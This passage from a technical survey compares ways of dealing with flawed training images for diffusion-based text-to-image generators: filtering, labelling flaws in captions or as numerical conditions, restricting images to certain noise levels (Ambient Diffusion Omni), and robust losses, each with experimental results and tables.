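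The distance in the last row averages Fréchet distances from six image-recognition networks. It was worse for the filtered model at all 32 checkpoints, but the team cautions that the measure may be unfair when training sets differ. A model trained on more of LAION could score better just because its pictures look more like LAION. The GenEval drop of 0.024 is close to the 0.025 drop in Liang and colleagues' model when they kept half of their images. The MOSS-Image team trained only one model on each set, so the small differences could be chance, but the drop in the text score from 0.524 to 0.118 is almost certainly too large for that.

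The report does not explain why writing suffered, but the filter's criteria suggest a cause. An image had to meet all of these conditions:

- at least 192 pixels in each direction, and neither side more than about three times the other;
- entropy of at least 4;
- average brightness between 0.1 and 0.9;
- saturation below 0.8;
- watermarks on less than a tenth of its area;
- a "natural score" of at least 0.2, which the report does not define.

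A printed page would often fail the brightness and entropy limits. A page that is 92% white and 8% black has an average brightness of 0.92, which is too high. If entropy means, as it usually does, the number of bits needed to describe how brightness varies, the page scores about 0.4. Real pages have some grey at the edges of letters, but many would still score well below the minimum of 4. A brightly coloured poster could fail the saturation limit, and photographs may get higher natural scores than graphics.

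Other common filters have a similar bias. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) found that images with a lot of text and little colour tend to get low aesthetic scores. Some teams make up for the lost text images with synthetic ones. The *Mage-Flow* (2026) team removed nearly empty and document-like images, then added synthetic images of writing in many fonts and languages. The Qwen-Image team also added such images.

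Builders can look for this problem before training by calculating what share of each kind of image the filter keeps. If it keeps 43% of all images but only 5% of those with writing, their share of the training set falls to about a ninth of what it was. The same check for each subject on the target list would show whether the filter has removed the pangolin images.

### Stating the flaw in the caption

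The MOSS-Image team dropped the additional filter and adopted the rule "annotate rather than filter". Its final training set still contains watermarks, blurry faces and compression damage, and the captions mention them. A generator trained with the caption "an office with a watermark across the middle" can link the mark to the word "watermark" rather than to offices. The team still removed duplicates and AI-generated images, and some of its sources had already filtered out watermarked or unsafe images.

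When captions mention flaws, fewer flawed images match ordinary prompts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 office photographs have watermarks, and the captions mention 90 of them. A prompt for an office without a watermark then resembles the captions of the other 910 photographs, of which 10 have watermarks. Contamination for this prompt falls from 10% to 1.1%.

The original web captions probably weaken this effect, because they seldom mention watermarks and the team still used them 20% of the time where they existed. In the office example, the marked photographs would then appear without any mention of the watermark 28% of the time, and contamination would be about 3%. Some of the new captions are only one short sentence and may also leave out the flaw.

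The team did not test the labels separately. Both generators in its filtering experiment learned from new captions, and the report does not compare captions that mention the flaws with captions that omit them. The finished model renders long texts very accurately, but many other choices could explain that.

LACON, Liang and colleagues' method, comes closer to a test. Instead of writing flaws into captions, they gave the generator five numbers for each image, one for each quality that their filter had used. Each quality has several reference points, and training learns a list of numbers for each point. An image's label is a weighted average of these lists, with weights proportional to

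u = exp( −(s − p)² / (2k²) )

where s is the image's score, p is a reference point and k is half the distance between neighbouring points. For aesthetic scores the points are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. An image with a score of 6.2 gets about 67% of the label for 6.5, 30% of the label for 5.5 and 3% of the label for 7.5. This works slightly better than sorting images into fixed bins, because images with nearly equal scores always get nearly equal labels.

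The researchers set all five labels to good values when generating images. The labelled model, trained on all 110 million images, scored 0.709 on GenEval and 77.3 on DPG-Bench, with an FID of 12.0, better than any model trained on a filtered set. Applying guidance to each label as well as to the prompt improved the scores further, to 0.716, 78.1 and 11.2. Giving the unlabelled model a negative prompt (a list of flaws to avoid, such as "watermark" and "bad composition") made almost no difference.

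Training with labels also beat training on the best filtered set for a smaller diffusion model and two generators of a different type, so the advantage is unlikely to be chance. Liang and colleagues conclude that bad images are useful if they are labelled as bad. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because they never trained a labelled model on the filtered set. Labels let a model generate images like the best ones in its training set, which could have raised the scores even without the bad images. The FID comparison also favours good-looking output, since the reference set, MJHQ-30K, consists of high-quality Midjourney pictures.

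A builder could separate the two explanations by training four models, on filtered and unfiltered images, each with and without labels. If labels helped the filtered model as much as the unfiltered one, the builder could filter first and avoid storing and captioning the discarded images.

### Using an image only at noise levels that hide its flaw

Removing an image discards everything in it, including the parts that are fine. Daras and colleagues instead choose the noise levels at which to use each image. At high noise a blurred photograph and a sharp one look the same, as the contraction theorem from the section on predicting the effect implies for blur that changes an image only slightly. Their method, Ambient Diffusion Omni, finds out how much noise each image needs:

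1. The builders divide images into a good set and a questionable set, for example with an automatic quality score.
2. They add noise at many levels to both sets and train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier also receives the noise level.
3. For each questionable image, they find the lowest noise level at which the classifier's average probability of "good" rises above a threshold just under 50%, such as 45%. This is the image's minimum noise level, σ_min.
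4. They add that much noise to the image once and keep only the noisy version, which hides the damaged detail.
5. They train the denoiser on this version only at noise levels above σ_min. Good images have a minimum of zero and take part at every level.

Step 4 changes the training formula, because the program no longer compares the estimate with a clean image. If y is the stored noisy version and z is the same image after adding more noise up to level σ, training reduces

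‖ α · D(z; σ) + (1 − α) · z − y ‖², with α = 1 − σ_min²/σ²

With σ_min = 2 and σ = 4, α is 0.75. A quarter of the noise variance in z was already in y, so the best guess at y is three quarters of the clean estimate plus one quarter of z. Minimising this error still trains the denoiser to estimate the image without any noise.

On the blurred CIFAR-10 sets, the method beat training on only the sharp tenth of the images at every blur strength. The table also includes a simpler version that gives all blurred images the same minimum.

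| Blur, in pixels | Average σ_min | FID, one minimum for all | FID, a minimum for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 2.47 | 2.44 |
| 0.6 | 1.38 | not reported | 5.34 |
| 0.8 | 1.93 | 6.66 | 6.00 |
| 1.0 | 2.84 | 6.95 | 6.16 |

With the lightest blur, the method does almost no better than using all the images normally. With the heaviest blur, using the images normally raised FID to 45.32, but the method gets a modest benefit from them. JPEG compression gave similar results, with an FID of 4.72 for light compression and 6.67 for severe.

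In these tests, the classifier learned from equal numbers of sharp and blurred images, which took more sharp images than the generator had. A builder may not have those extra images. When the classifier learned from the generator's own training set instead, FID for a blur of 0.6 pixels rose from 5.34 to 6.04, still well below 8.79.

### Cats that improve a model of dogs

Off-subject images are useful at the low end of the noise range. To remove a little noise from a patch of fur, the denoiser needs only the surrounding pixels, and it hardly matters whether the fur belongs to a cat or a dog. With more noise, it needs more of the picture. Daras and colleagues measured how much by giving a trained denoiser larger and larger crops at each noise level until its error nearly stopped falling.

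They then trained a second classifier to distinguish crops of cats from crops of dogs. For each cat photograph, they found the largest crop size at which the classifier could not reliably do this, and converted that size to a noise level, σ_max. They used the photograph in training at noise levels below σ_max.

A model trained on about 500 photographs of dogs had an FID of 12.08. Adding cats in this way lowered it to 8.92. Using one limit for all cats was less effective, with an FID of 9.85 at a limit of 0.1, 11.14 at 0.2 and 12.07 at 0.025. Abstract computer-made patterns also helped a little (10.98). Adding dogs to a model of cats barely lowered its FID, from 5.20 to 5.11, while adding photographs of wild animals lowered it to 4.89.

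An image can therefore be useful at noise levels above σ_min and below σ_max, but not in between. Daras and colleagues call this gap the donut paradox. At these middle levels, there is too little noise to hide the difference between a blurred dog and a sharp one, and the denoiser uses so much of the picture that a cat can't substitute for a dog. In a set with a few sharp dogs, many blurred dogs and many cats, only the sharp dogs are useful for training at some of these levels. The method can get more out of a limited number of good images, but it still needs them.

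### From small images to a text-to-image generator

The method may help less on ordinary photographs than on artificially blurred ones. Daras and colleagues also tested it on ImageNet, treating the 10% of images with the highest automatic quality scores as good and the rest as questionable. FID against held-out photographs was 2.78 without guidance and 2.53 with it, compared with 2.88 and 2.73 for a model that used all images equally. FID against the training photographs was the same for both models without guidance.

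Their text-to-image experiment used about 38 million images from four collections. DiffusionDB, one of the four, supplied 10.7 million, mostly from old versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers used the DiffusionDB images only at noise levels above 2 and treated all the others as good, including 4.2 million from Midjourney. FID fell from 12.37 to 10.61, and GenEval rose from 0.44 to 0.47.

They picked the value 2 by hand without trying others, so another value might work better. The comparison model used all four collections equally, and they do not report a model trained without DiffusionDB. The experiment therefore shows that restricting poor images is better than using them normally, but it does not show that restricting them is better than removing them.

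A popular alternative is to train on everything and then fine-tune on the best images. In the same study, fine-tuning gave a slightly better FID (10.27) but less variety than the restricted model. It scored 3.22, compared with 3.65, on a diversity measure that is roughly a count of how many different images a model produces. The choice between them depends on whether users want many different pictures for the same prompt.

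*Alchemist* (2025) found that overly strict quality thresholds also skewed the content of a fine-tuning set, and that models trained on it matched their prompts less well. The final fine-tuning set in *SeFi-Image* (2026) seems designed to avoid this. It has about 650,000 images, including 200,000 with Chinese text, and some images were deliberately kept for their layout, style or variety. Fine-tuning on safe images can also weaken the effect of earlier filtering, as described in the section on training experiments.

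The noise method works much better for blur and compression than for colour shifts, low contrast, fog or masked areas, which remain visible until the noise is very strong. Noise that strong leaves hardly anything of the image to learn from, so using the method is effectively the same as removing the image.

### Giving badly fitting images less weight

The other three responses require someone to identify the flawed images first. A robust loss, by contrast, reduces the influence of any image that the denoiser predicts badly. Li and Dong (2026), in *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, start from m, the squared error for one noisy image multiplied by a weight for its noise level. Standard training minimises the average of m. One of their alternatives, the Hellinger loss, minimises the average of

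4 · (1 − e^(−m/4))

The slope of this formula is e^(−m/4), so each image's influence is multiplied by that factor. An image with m = 0.1 keeps about 98% of its influence, and one with m = 8 keeps about 13.5%.

Under squared error, an image with m = 8 pulls four times as hard as one with m = 0.5, because its error is four times as large. The Hellinger loss multiplies these pulls by 0.135 and 0.88 respectively, so the image with the larger error pulls only about 0.6 times as hard as the other. Under this loss, the pull weakens as the error grows once m exceeds 2.

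Li and Dong trained small models on CIFAR-10 and damaged up to 30% of the images with patches of noise, blur, scattered black and white pixels, or changed contrast. They also tested a second loss, the negative exponential divergence (NED), which reduces the influence of large errors somewhat more. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of FID over three training runs.

| Damaged images | Squared error | Hellinger loss | NED loss |
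|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.4 ± 12.3 | 31.8 ± 1.7 | 32.4 ± 2.4 |
| 10% | 48.8 ± 11.0 | 40.5 ± 5.7 | 39.8 ± 3.8 |
| 20% | 67.7 ± 32.6 | 66.5 ± 27.9 | 62.2 ± 18.3 |
| 30% | 93.0 ± 29.6 | 91.9 ± 33.4 | 77.5 ± 19.7 |

At 30% contamination, the NED loss lowered FID from 93.0 to 77.5, while the Hellinger loss made almost no difference. With only three runs each, the 15.5-point gap has a standard error of about 20 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Li and Dong also report one run in which FID was 56.2 with the Hellinger loss and 94.0 with Huber, an older robust loss. But the Hellinger loss averaged 91.9 over three runs at the same contamination rate, so a single run is weak evidence of which loss is better.

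Khrapov and colleagues used a related loss, pseudo-Huber, in the fine-tuning experiments described above. For an error x in one number, it is

δ² · ( √(1 + x²/δ²) − 1 )

This loss behaves like squared error when x is much smaller than δ and like absolute error when x is much larger. With δ = 0.1, an error of 0.05 produces 89% of the gradient it would under squared error, and an error of 1 produces 10%.

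δ varied with the noise level, rising from 0.1 at the highest noise, where the subject takes shape, to 1 at the lowest, where ordinary squared error restores fine detail better. With 45% unrelated images, the average loss of similarity was 0.10, compared with 0.20 for squared error. Keeping δ at 0.1 throughout gave no benefit on average (0.21).

The scheduled version did better on five of the seven sets and worse on two. On those two, a toy and a cat, training with squared error had lost almost no performance, so there was little to recover. Each set had at most 17 images, so a person could also find the unrelated ones by eye in a minute.

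### Rare images and blurred images under a robust loss

The main objection to robust losses is that a large error doesn't mean an image is bad. The denoiser also predicts rare subjects badly, because it has seen few of them. If a typical pangolin photograph has m = 8 and a typical dog photograph has m = 1, the Hellinger loss gives the pangolin a weight of 0.135 and the dog a weight of 0.78. Forty pangolin photographs then have about as much total weight as seven dog photographs. Li and Dong acknowledge that strong down-weighting may discard useful information when contamination is mild and may suppress informative images early in training, when most errors are large.

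Conversely, bad images can have small errors. A blurred photograph has little fine detail, so it is probably easier to denoise than a sharp one, and a robust loss would then leave its weight almost unchanged. It would also leave the weight of images with a common watermark almost unchanged once the model has learned to draw the watermark. Robust losses protect best against a small number of images that resemble neither the target nor each other.

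Robust losses can also reduce variety when the training data is clean. If image A has probability 0.7 and image B has 0.3, the best estimate under absolute error is A, and B has no influence. FID alone may not show the reduced variety clearly.

### Choosing a response

Nobody appears to have compared all four responses on the same images. Builders who try this should train every model for the same number of steps and include one trained on all the images without special treatment. They should also fine-tune all the models on the same set before the final comparison, since a difference that disappears in fine-tuning may not be worth the extra work.

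These responses also work well together. A builder might remove empty and corrupted files, label watermarks, and train on blurred photographs only at high noise levels. It makes sense to decide separately for each subject, because a general generator can lose a million mediocre photographs of dogs without much harm, but not its only forty photographs of pangolins.

| Response | Suits | Main drawback | Evidence |
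|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the images | Corrupted or nearly empty files, and heavy damage to subjects with plenty of good images | Can remove writing and rare subjects | In large text-to-image tests, mild filtering helped slightly at best and strict filtering did harm |
| Label the flaws | Flaws that software recognises reliably, such as watermarks | Flaws without a label still affect ordinary prompts | Numerical labels on all images beat the best filter, but nobody tested labels on filtered images, or flaws in captions separately |
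| Restrict by noise level | Blur, compression and related subjects, when good images are scarce | Helps little with colour shifts, fog or masked areas | Clear gains on small images, and one text-to-image test without a comparison to removal |
| Reduce the weight of bad fits | A few scattered strays that no detector finds | Also weakens rare subjects, and probably misses blur | Uncertain gains on CIFAR-10, and better results in five of seven small fine-tuning sets |
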